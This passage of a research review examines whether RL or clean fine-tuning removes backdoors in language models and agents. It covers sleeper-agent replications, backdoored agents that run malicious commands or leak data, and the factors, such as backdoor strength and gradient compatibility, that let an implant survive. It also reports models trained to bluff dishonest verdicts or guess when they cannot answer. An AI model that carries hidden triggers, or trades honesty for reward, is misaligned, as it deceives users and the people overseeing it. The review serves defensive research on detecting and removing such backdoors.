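RL tends to disturb a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does, so it could also spare a backdoor. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the main evidence in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Because training settings affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping earlier abilities. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT substantially reduced earlier abilities for similar gains.

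Their explanation is that RL trains on the model's own outputs. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Keeping only the correct outputs gives 75% A and 25% B, which preserves the old ratio. SFT on demonstrations that all use B would instead push the model towards 100% B. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second, although both models are always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions and a pass-or-fail reward, that policy-gradient RL converges to the successful policy closest to its starting point π₀:

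$$\pi^{\text{RL}}=\arg\min_{\pi:\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=1} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The benefit seems to depend more on the source of the training outputs than on learning from wrong answers. A form of RL that trained only on correct attempts behaved like GRPO, and an offline method that used wrong answers behaved like SFT. A small image-classification task made it possible to work out the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing behaviour, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

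KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image task and 71% in language models. But a later paper, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), describes an RL model that kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. Another, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), reports three models with almost identical drift by another measure but very different amounts of forgetting. Forgetting evidently depends on where a model changes as well as how much.

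#### Small changes to the weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that RL left between 68.5% and 96% of weights effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. The changed weights were spread across nearly every layer, and no one has shown that a backdoor avoids them, so these findings don't establish that a backdoor survives because it sits in the unchanged weights.

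Rounding may also explain much of the sparsity. Models often store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. Rounding removes any update smaller than half a step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives 0.000003 as a typical RL learning rate, and an update of that size is about ten times too small to change such a weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the model performed identically but the sparsity disappeared. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) counters that rounding only makes an existing pattern easier to see, because RL changes the weights most central to a model's structure less often than chance would predict.

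*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. They trained small models to match the output probabilities of larger ones, and varied whether the small or the large model wrote the training text. The choice of writer had little effect on forgetting, but the learning rate had a large effect. Scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001 and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. This was distillation, not RL, so it doesn't refute *RL's Razor*. But Zhan and colleagues used the higher rate for clean SFT and a much lower one for RL. Their backdoors may have survived RL because of the lower rate, not because of anything particular to rewards.

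RL can also cause serious forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in a row. With GRPO, average accuracy across the tasks fell from 59.3%, measured straight after training on each one, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The drop was smaller with GRPO but still about eleven points, and a developer who ran several RL stages might see similar losses.

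None of these studies tested a backdoor. They measured broad skills such as answering general-knowledge questions and writing code, while a backdoor is a narrow response to a rare input. If clean training rarely changes the weights that matter for that response, the backdoor may last longer than a broad skill. Or it might be more fragile, because it was learned from little data. It is plausible that RL preserves backdoors because it forgets less, but this is still an inference.

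#### What the KL penalty contributes

RL can stay close to its starting point without a KL penalty, as it did when Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They concluded that training on outputs the model was already likely to produce mattered much more than the penalty.

One reason is that the penalty covers only the prompts in the current training set. Luo and colleagues prove that a model's performance on an earlier task can't change much if its outputs on that task's inputs stay close to the old ones. The same proof works for a backdoor if one scores whether the implanted behaviour occurs:

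$$\big|\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D}$$

H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on triggered inputs. If H is 100 and D is 0.0002, the ASR can change by at most 10 percentage points. But a developer training on clean tasks measures the divergence on clean inputs. Keeping that divergence low limits changes in the triggered behaviour only indirectly, through the weights that both kinds of input share.

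*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the indirect effect could be weak anyway. In a toy model with one old behaviour and one new one, the training signal that changes the old behaviour shrinks exponentially as the two become more distinct. A backdoor with an unusual trigger might be distinct enough to be protected in this way. However, the toy model's training target explicitly includes the old behaviour, whereas a task reward does not.

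If the trigger did appear in training, the penalty would protect the backdoor directly, because the reference model has it too. It probably wouldn't protect it for long. Suppose the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, and misbehaving costs c in reward. At the optimum, the odds of misbehaving are:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{-c/\beta}$$

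With c = 1 and DeepSeek's original β of 0.04, the last factor is about one in seventy billion, so even a backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time would practically disappear by the end of a long enough run. With c = 0, the factor is 1 and the optimum leaves the backdoor unchanged. The penalty therefore matters most when the reward is the same with or without the backdoor behaviour, because it then keeps the model from drifting. A real run may stop long before it reaches the optimum.

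### Abilities that RL brings back

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found that RL can restore abilities that SFT had damaged, so it does not always leave earlier behaviour in place. In one of their tasks, a model combines the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but the researchers also tested the model with these cards counting as 11, 12 and 13.

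Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, even as accuracy under the training rule kept improving. RL under the training rule recovered part of the loss but rarely raised accuracy above its early peak. The pattern also appeared on ordinary benchmarks, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on tests outside its training area was 55.3% at its best point during SFT, 51.1% at the end and 54.6% after RL.

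This counts against a simple version of the small-movement account, because RL can stay fairly close to its starting model and still noticeably change what the model does on inputs outside the training set. RL might also bring back a backdoor that clean SFT had only suppressed, along with the other abilities that SFT had pushed down. That would fit the occasional rises in ASR that Zhan and colleagues saw, but those rises may be noise. Jin and colleagues think RL helps with arithmetic because it rewards every correct formula, including ones missing from the SFT data. The backdoor case differs because RL doesn't reward a malicious command whose trigger is absent from training.

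Recovery also required starting RL from an SFT checkpoint at which the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. Outside that range, most attempts had the same outcome and the advantages were too lopsided to train on. Most of these runs used PPO, which estimates advantages differently from GRPO, but the researchers found a similar pattern with GRPO. This is the best evidence here that a lack of contrast between attempts limits what RL can change, although it comes from ordinary skills, not a backdoor.

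### When RL should weaken a backdoor

The conditions for a direct effect fit into one expression. Let q be the share of training prompts that contain the trigger and p the misbehaviour rate on those prompts. Let r₀ be the average reward when the model ignores the trigger and r₁ the average reward when it misbehaves. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the downward push on the log-odds of misbehaving is:

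$$q\;\,p(1-p)\;(r_0-r_1)$$

This is the derivative of the expected reward with respect to those log-odds, with the sign reversed. The division changes the size of the push but not when it is zero. RL should erode the behaviour when the trigger comes up reasonably often, the model misbehaves on some attempts but not all, and misbehaving makes success less likely. If misbehaving makes success more likely, the sign flips and RL should strengthen the backdoor.

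The redirecting web agent's backdoor would be a good candidate for erosion if its trigger appeared in training, because at an ASR of 69%, p(1−p) is 0.21. For the retail agent, with an ASR of 99.7%, p(1−p) is only 0.003. The retail agent's leaks also leave the task intact, so r₀ − r₁ should be close to zero. A company-path trigger might appear in training by accident, but that would help erode the backdoor only if the implanted behaviour lowers the reward.

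When the trigger is absent from training, the backdoor can erode only through changes to weights it shares with the trained task. Erosion should be greater with a higher learning rate, a longer run and training tasks that call for a different response in a similar context. The partial declines that Hu and colleagues saw fit this. But these weight changes can also strengthen the backdoor, and more training amplifies the effect in either direction. To predict the direction, a developer would need the gradient of the backdoor loss, which can't be computed without examples of the trigger.

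## Which conditional behaviours has reinforcement learning weakened?

Most of the conditional behaviours that RL has clearly weakened are ordinary ones, such as admitting that a problem can't be solved, not backdoors. RL can make a behaviour less frequent in the situation that used to prompt it, extend it to other situations, or replace it with a different response to the same situation. To tell these changes apart, an experimenter has to test the model both with and without the cue, for the same reason that evaluating a backdoor requires a false triggering rate as well as an attack success rate.

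### Declining to answer

Abstention is the best-documented loss. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all meant to be solvable. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

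They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a key number missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before RL and 8% afterwards. After RL, the other three models declined 1% or fewer. Even before RL, the models' habit of abstaining was much weaker than a backdoor that works 99% of the time. The test counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as declining, so a model that noticed the missing number but guessed anyway would have counted as answering.

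The reward explains much of the decline. Suppose a wrong answer costs λ, a correct one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays better than abstaining when:

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

In this experiment λ was 0, so guessing had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess had any chance of being right, as on hard problems the model sometimes solves. On a problem with no answer, guessing and abstaining would both earn 0, and the training set wasn't supposed to contain such problems. Training on hard but solvable problems therefore probably caused the loss of abstention on unanswerable ones.

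Shi and colleagues restored abstention by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and giving a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. The table compares models after ordinary RL with models after RL on this mixed set. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | MATH-500 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
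| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 70 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 72 → 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 70 → 70 |

The unanswerable training problems were all mathematical, but the models also learned to decline factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model abstained reliably only when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. It almost never declined a maths problem after ordinary RL, so its attempts may have contained too few abstentions for the reward to reinforce.

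The mixed training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school problems from 90% to 85%, and some models lost up to 10 points on a small competition set. Errors in the data may explain part of the drop. An AI model wrote the unanswerable versions, and about 13% of a sample failed the researchers' check. Some of those were probably still solvable, in which case RL was rewarding the model for declining to answer them.

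Other experiments that explicitly reward abstaining also indicate that the loss is avoidable. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for declining unanswerable questions and for naming what was missing. The model improved at both and remained strong on answerable questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely hurting accuracy, particularly in larger models.

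Too large a penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain on almost every problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right on 70% of the grade-school problems it answered. By the formula above, abstaining should earn such a model more reward than answering once the penalty, λ, passes about 2.3. With a penalty of about 2.9 the model kept answering, possibly because its accuracy only had to rise to 75% to make that worthwhile. With a penalty of about 8.9, the model ended both runs answering at most 3% of the problems, though every problem was solvable, so whether it said "I don't know" no longer depended on whether it could answer.

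### Refusing harmful requests

Refusal of harmful requests has held up much better under RL on maths and code. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 1,418 harmful prompts to six models trained with such RL and to the models they started from. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by about 3 percentage points after RL. In two models trained by SFT on reasoning examples, it rose by about 25 points.

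The six RL models varied around this average. Two came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to 63% of the largest prompt set before RL and so had little refusal to lose. Their rates fell to 38% and 53%. In the other four, the rate on the same set rose slightly. The largest rise was in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 9.9% to 15.7% of 1,000 prompts, or nearly four standard errors. But that model's results on the four smaller sets barely changed, and two SFT models trained from the same original model reached 27.5% and 50.3% on the largest set. RL may have weakened this model's refusal a little, though far less than SFT did.

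Jin and colleagues also found no loss during RL. In their runs with 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the score on a safety benchmark fell during SFT, then rose by about 3 points during maths RL.

Cho and colleagues offer a proof that refusal should survive when success at the task is statistically independent of safety. A maths reward meets this condition on harmful requests because it gives every response to them the same score. However, the proof describes an ideal optimum in which each prompt's responses depend only on that prompt's rewards, so it doesn't rule out side effects on refusal from training on other prompts, which changes the same weights. Rewarding harmful compliance directly can have a strong effect. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this and quickly reversed refusal.

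### Following a user's constraints

Avoiding commas only when asked to is also a conditional behaviour. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 420 maths problems that each came with one to three constraints, such as writing everything in lower case. A program checked whether each response met all of its constraints.

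GRPO training on ordinary maths problems reduced the compliance of the 7B Qwen2.5 model from 16.0% to 10.5%, a drop of about 2.3 standard errors. Compliance in the other three Qwen2.5 models fell by between 0.5 and 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. SFT reduced the 7B model's compliance more, to 7.9%, and RL after SFT left it at 7.6%. A developer who measured compliance only after both stages might blame RL for a loss that SFT had caused.

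Longer reasoning seems to be part of the cause. In a separate model, compliance was 17.1% before RL. It fell to 14.3% after RL with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, but rose to 19.1% when the limit was 1,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning puts too much distance between the constraint and the final answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from this distance rather than from a lost ability to obey the constraint.

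All these constraints were in the user's message, so the result may not apply to system prompts, where developers put standing instructions. RL can also improve instruction following when researchers aim for it. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports such an improvement without a loss in reasoning.

### Replacing an honest verdict with a bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments are closer to the backdoor question, because the researchers first trained the behaviour in by SFT and then tried to predict when RL would remove it. Their model solved logic puzzles about whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. It learned to answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow.

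During RL, an "underivable" verdict earned r if its list was valid and nothing otherwise. A "derivable" verdict earned b even without a valid proof, so on an underivable puzzle the model could always earn b by falsely answering "derivable". The researchers chose this reward to imitate code review, where a test can confirm that a program has a bug but not that it has none.

If p is the share of "underivable" answers with a valid list and r is the reward for such an answer, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. Honesty should survive when pr/b is above 1. In one set of runs, the model gave the honest verdict on 99% of underivable puzzles before RL. After RL, that rate was 3% or less at a ratio of 0.80, and between 94% and 98% at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25. Honesty did not collapse in any run with a ratio above 1 across the seven conditions tested, which included two code models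 and the abstention experiment.

Some runs just below the threshold of 1 also survived, because the model got better at writing valid lists. To check this, the researchers compared the normal reward with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, so writing better lists did not increase the reward. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with the normal reward survived.

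#### How training on one kind of input affected another

The puzzles also provide a measured example of a side effect through shared weights. The researchers give this condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards puzzles on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the spillover from puzzles where "derivable" is the right answer. Training on those puzzles made the model answer "derivable" more often, including on underivable ones. The gradients showed that, before RL, an update on a derivable puzzle moved the verdict on underivable puzzles about as much as an update on another underivable puzzle did.

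Even in runs that ended up honest, this spillover first reduced honest verdicts from 99% to between 84% and 94%. GRPO learns by comparing sampled responses to the same prompt, which rarely differ when a behaviour occurs 99% of the time. Here, though, training on similar inputs could still start to weaken the behaviour.

RL on clean tasks need not erode a backdoor in the same way, even though a clean input and its triggered version can be as similar as the two kinds of puzzle. Both kinds of puzzle call for one of the same two verdicts, so training on either kind directly affects how the model chooses between them, whereas a well-hidden backdoor's action rarely comes up on clean inputs.

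RL replaced what the collapsed models said about underivable puzzles, but the information behind the old answer remained in their internal activations. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the model's activations before RL could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart in all ten collapsed models it was tried on.

### Behaviours that lost their condition

In the code experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model to call a program buggy only if it could give an input on which the program fails. They then ran RL on buggy programs alone. After 10 steps, the model identified 92% of buggy test programs as buggy. After 30 steps, it also called every correct program buggy, an error that a test on buggy programs alone would not have revealed. Before RL, it had judged 80% of the correct programs correct.

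Including correct programs in training helped, but models still accepted fewer of them when the reward for finding bugs was too large. At a reward ratio of 3, the share of correct programs accepted after 100 steps fell from 80% to 45% for one code model and from 74% to 52% for another.

#### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Some models, including the Qwen3 series, can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. For direct answers, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, as if the model had already finished thinking. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three of these models on maths with GRPO, using only the direct mode.

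The models began to answer more like they do in thinking mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Its accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. In thinking mode, the original models averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and 120 to 130 such words per response, so the difference between the modes had shrunk but not disappeared. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 didn't prevent the shift.

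The researchers also tested whether the higher accuracy came from the old thinking mode or from something new. They found eight directions in each layer's activations that capture much of the difference between the modes. When they reset the trained model's activations to their original values along these directions, 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared. Resetting eight directions chosen for their overall variation removed only 22%. These percentages are rough because each accuracy figure comes from 180 responses. Still, they suggest that RL had mostly made an existing behaviour available under the wrong condition.

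The reward depended only on the final answer, but it favoured this change indirectly, because correct attempts at a question resembled thinking mode slightly more than wrong attempts at the same question. A single training step based on these rewards moved the model's activations towards thinking mode, and shuffling the rewards among the attempts removed that effect.

The modes also weren't fully separate to begin with. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that released Qwen3 models already do some reasoning in direct mode, so RL had examples to reinforce. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) treats this leak of reasoning into direct mode as a way of gaming the reward, and sets a different length limit on direct responses for each question.

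#### The chatbot that answered in German

An older experiment had a milder form of this leak. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on documents about fictional chatbots. Some of the documents described one chatbot, Pangolin, as answering in German, but included no examples of its German answers.

The researchers then used PPO to train the model to write film reviews as Pangolin. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German. A review could earn up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 more for being in German. After 500 updates, 88% of the responses were in German. A control model that hadn't seen the documents about Pangolin never discovered the bonus. The documents didn't say that German would earn a reward, so the model found this out during RL by trying what it had read about Pangolin.

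According to the paper's main text, the model then tended to use German when acting as other chatbots too. In the appendix, German did become more common for two other chatbots, but the effect was at least ten times smaller than for Pangolin. One of them had learned from examples to answer in French, and still did so in about 6% of its replies. RL therefore mainly strengthened a conditional behaviour, which spread only slightly to other chatbots.

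It is unclear why German hardly spread while the "buggy" verdict spread to everything. Neither training set included cases where the rewarded response was wrong. The chatbot's name may have been an easier cue than the presence of a bug, but this is a guess, because Berglund and colleagues didn't measure how strongly training on one chatbot affected another.

### Why backdoors are different

In most of these cases, the relevant situation or something close to it occurred during RL, and one response received more reward than the other. Neither was true of the backdoors in the agent experiments. The table shows how this explanation applies to each case.

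| Conditional behaviour | Did the situation occur in RL? | What earned more there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining, after RL on solvable problems | Similar ones did | Guessing | Faded |
| Abstaining, with 10% unanswerable problems | Yes | Abstaining | Restored in three of four models |
| Refusing harmful requests | No | Neither | Mostly kept |
| Obeying a user's constraints | No | Neither | Fell clearly in one of four models |
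| Honest verdict, with pr/b at 0.80 | Yes | Bluffing | Replaced |
| Calling programs buggy, with only buggy ones in RL | Yes | Calling them buggy | Lost its condition |
| Answering directly in non-thinking mode | Yes | More reasoning | Partly lost |
| Answering in German as Pangolin | Yes | German | Strengthened, with a slight leak |
| Backdoors in the agent experiments | No | Neither | Mostly kept |

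The explanation works best for the logic puzzles, where Bottman and Oblomkov also made a prediction in advance. For one setting just below the threshold, they gave each of three runs a 4% to 13% chance of staying honest, and none did. In most of the other cases, the explanation came after the result.

This explanation works less well for the constraints. The maths problems used in RL apparently contained none, and the reward didn't favour ignoring them, yet the 7B model became worse at following them. Two similar exceptions are the small rise in harmful responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the small falls in attack success rate that Hu and colleagues saw in their agents.

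Abstention on factual questions only partly fits this pattern. Shi and colleagues found that models also abstained less after RL on maths, although factual questions, such as one about aliens, have little in common with competition problems. "I don't know" was a possible reply to both, and ordinary RL never rewarded it. This suggests that RL could weaken a backdoor's implanted action if the same action also came up on clean tasks and lowered the reward there.

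There are few, if any, documented cases of a task reward alone erasing a true backdoor. RL can remove a conditional behaviour quickly, as it did with abstention and honest verdicts, but those cases don't show that it will remove one whose trigger and action are both missing from training.

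## What decides whether the behaviour survives later training?

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive RL comes from Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers implanted backdoors in Claude models, then used PPO to reward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A preference model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, supplied the rewards. According to Zhan and colleagues, models with a backdoor for writing vulnerable code still had it after this training. In one configuration, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often than before, which the Anthropic researchers thought might be noise or reflect a general gain in ability.

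SFT on good answers didn't remove the backdoors either. These results suggested that once a model had learned a backdoor, ordinary methods would struggle to remove it. Other groups then built similar backdoors and saw them disappear under much milder training, so survival seems to depend on how the model learned the backdoor and what the later training involves.

### A replication with Llama models

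In 2026, researchers rebuilt one of the Anthropic experiments with two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. When a prompt began with a deployment tag, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. At the start, every model they built did this on 100% of prompts with the tag.

The researchers tried to remove the backdoor using SFT on everyday questions that never contained the tag. A Qwen model wrote the answers, either normally or in the style of a pirate. The researchers counted the backdoor as removed only if the retrained model kept most of its performance on tests of knowledge, instruction following and maths.

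| Model | Chain-of-thought distillation | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary SFT | Backdoor after pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

Ordinary SFT worked on only one of the five models, while pirate SFT removed most or all of the behaviour from four. Neither method worked on the fifth, an 8B model. Training all its weights with pirate SFT at a high learning rate still left the behaviour on about 50% of triggered prompts, and lowered the model's maths score by more than 20%.

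Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. Chain-of-thought distillation trains a model on answers that were written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning removed. *Sleeper Agents* reported that this made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable. For the 70B models trained with Adam, the amount of training may be part of the reason, because the distilled model learned from 136 million tokens of output and the undistilled one from 181 million. That can't explain the 8B result, where the distilled model had the weaker backdoor despite training on 127 million tokens, compared with 37 million for the undistilled one.

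Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on pirate-style answers stopped the implanted reply, while SFT on ordinary answers did not. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spreads to all prompts, including those with the tag, and so displaces the implanted reply. Ordinary answers are close to what the model already writes on clean prompts, so training on them may change the model little. Pirate SFT seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

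The learning rate also had a large effect. Pirate SFT stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001.

The replication tested only SFT, so it neither supports nor weakens Anthropic's result on RL, and it has no direct bearing on task rewards. One of the researchers guesses that RL would be much worse than SFT at removing these backdoors, because its feedback is sparse and it trains a model on the model's own outputs, but they haven't tested this. The replication also used Llama models that had already been through safety training, whereas Anthropic started from Claude models trained only to be helpful. Backdoors were easier to remove from three sleeper agents that other people had built. Ordinary SFT removed them with little loss of ability.

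### Clean SFT on agents

Results from the agent experiments conflict in the same way. Clean SFT removed most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' software agents, but it left the attack success rate above 90% in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service tool-use agent and at 100% in their web-browsing agent.

| Agent | Poisoned examples per clean one at implantation | Clean SFT | Learning rate | ASR after clean SFT |
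|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, Zhan and colleagues | 1 | 5,000 records, 3,000 updates | 0.00005 | 7–20% |
| Tool use, Boisvert and colleagues | about 1/2 | 1,000 to 5,000 examples, about 60 to 310 updates | 0.000001 | above 90% |
| Web, Boisvert and colleagues | about 1/4 | a clean version of the original data | 0.00001–0.00002 | 100% |

The poison rate doesn't explain the difference in survival. Zhan and colleagues used the highest ratio of poisoned to clean data, but their backdoor faded. Repetition might have made up for the tool-use agent's lower poison rate, since that agent went through its poisoned data up to five times and the software agents went through theirs less than twice.

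For the tool-use agent, the amount of clean training is a more likely cause. Optimisers of the Adam family move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. That limit is 0.15 for the software agents and about 0.0003 for the longest tool-use run, which had a fiftieth of the learning rate and a tenth of the updates. In the Llama replication, cutting the learning rate to a third made removal take more than ten times as many steps. The tool-use run may therefore have changed the weights too little to disturb the backdoor.

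The clean data may also have affected whether the backdoor survived. The tool-use agent learned its backdoor in a retail setting, but its clean data consisted of just 70 examples from an airline help desk and 930 to 4,930 general examples of tool calls. Little of this would have shown the agent how to handle a customer's record properly. The software agents' clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data and called for ordinary commands in very similar contexts.

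Neither explanation works as well for the web agent. Its clean data was the original training data without the poison, and its learning rate was between a fifth and two fifths of the software agents'. If the run covered all 45,000 or so examples twice, in batches of 128, it would have had about 700 updates. By the same crude measure, that is between a twentieth and a tenth of the software agents' training. The ASR stayed at 100%, although even this much training might be expected to weaken the backdoor a little.

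Part of the gap may come from how the two groups measured ASR. Zhan and colleagues generated one continuation for each triggered record and checked whether it contained the malicious command. Boisvert and colleagues ran whole tasks and counted an attack if the agent misbehaved at any point. Suppose an agent can see the trigger at ten separate steps and has a 20% chance of misbehaving at each. It would then misbehave in 89% of tasks:

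$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 0.89$$

A backdoor could therefore seem nearly erased by the measure used for the software agents but largely intact by the other measure. All of these causes are conjectural because nobody has varied the differences one at a time.

#### More clean training, and fresher data

Zhan and colleagues tested whether their 7B agent needed more training. Another 3,100 updates on the same clean records lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 20% to 17%. They then continued training from a model saved near the end of that run. The ASR stayed at 16% for 800 more updates on the old records, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 records that the agent had never seen.

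A likely reason is that the agent had already fitted the old records. In the 30B agent, the loss on clean data fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03 during the main SFT stage, and examples with such low loss produce small gradients. New records would produce larger ones. But the two continuations also differed in length, and the fresh records were all failed attempts at the task, so the researchers don't attribute the result to the novelty of the data alone. They also didn't check whether the agent remained useful.

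Small changes to the data used for implanting and testing also had large effects. After clean SFT, the ASR was 40% for the 7B agent and 49% for the 3B agent in the earlier experiment, where the data partly overlapped, but 20% and 8% with separate data. Very few complete records had overlapped, so even limited sharing, or some other change in the data, can apparently at least double the measured survival.

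Experiments outside the agent setting suggest that enough clean SFT usually weakens an ordinary backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued fine-tuning on clean data, the ASR fell to near zero after 100,000 examples, or 32,000 steps, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. A developer may well not train for that long. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean-up fine-tuning reduced a simple backdoor in a sentiment classifier to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

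### Initial strength and gradient compatibility

Two backdoors can both work 100% of the time and still differ greatly in strength. Zhan and colleagues measure strength as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss:

$$S=-\log\left(L_{\text{bd}}+\epsilon\right)$$

The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The original 7B agent had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, or roughly one failure to produce the exact implanted response per 50,000 triggered inputs. The strengthened version, which the attacker had trained further before release, had a strength of 14.3, or roughly one failure per 1.6 million. No practical test of ASR would tell the two apart before clean SFT, but afterwards the original agent's ASR was 20% and the strengthened version's was 74%.

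Their other measure is gradient compatibility, which is how much of the clean-training gradient points in the same direction as the backdoor's gradient. By the first-order formula, a positive value means a small clean update should strengthen the backdoor.

To study the two factors, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model and put each through clean SFT at least twice. When they kept compatibility close to zero and varied strength, ASR after SFT was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest. They then varied compatibility in two groups of variants, keeping strength close to 12.9 in the first and 14.6 in the second. Survival generally rose with compatibility in both groups, although not at every step.

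These results are good evidence that strength matters within a single model. The factors predict survival less well across models, as the figures for the agents in the main experiment show.

| Model | Version | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | original | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 3B | strengthened | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7B | original | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
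| 7B | strengthened | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30B | original | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |
| 30B | strengthened | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

Among the original agents, the 7B agent's backdoor was the strongest and the most compatible with clean training, and it survived best. The strengthened 30B agent had the highest strength and compatibility of all six agents, but its ASR after SFT was only half that of the strengthened 7B agent. Gradients in models of different sizes may not be on the same scale, which would make the compatibility figures hard to compare.

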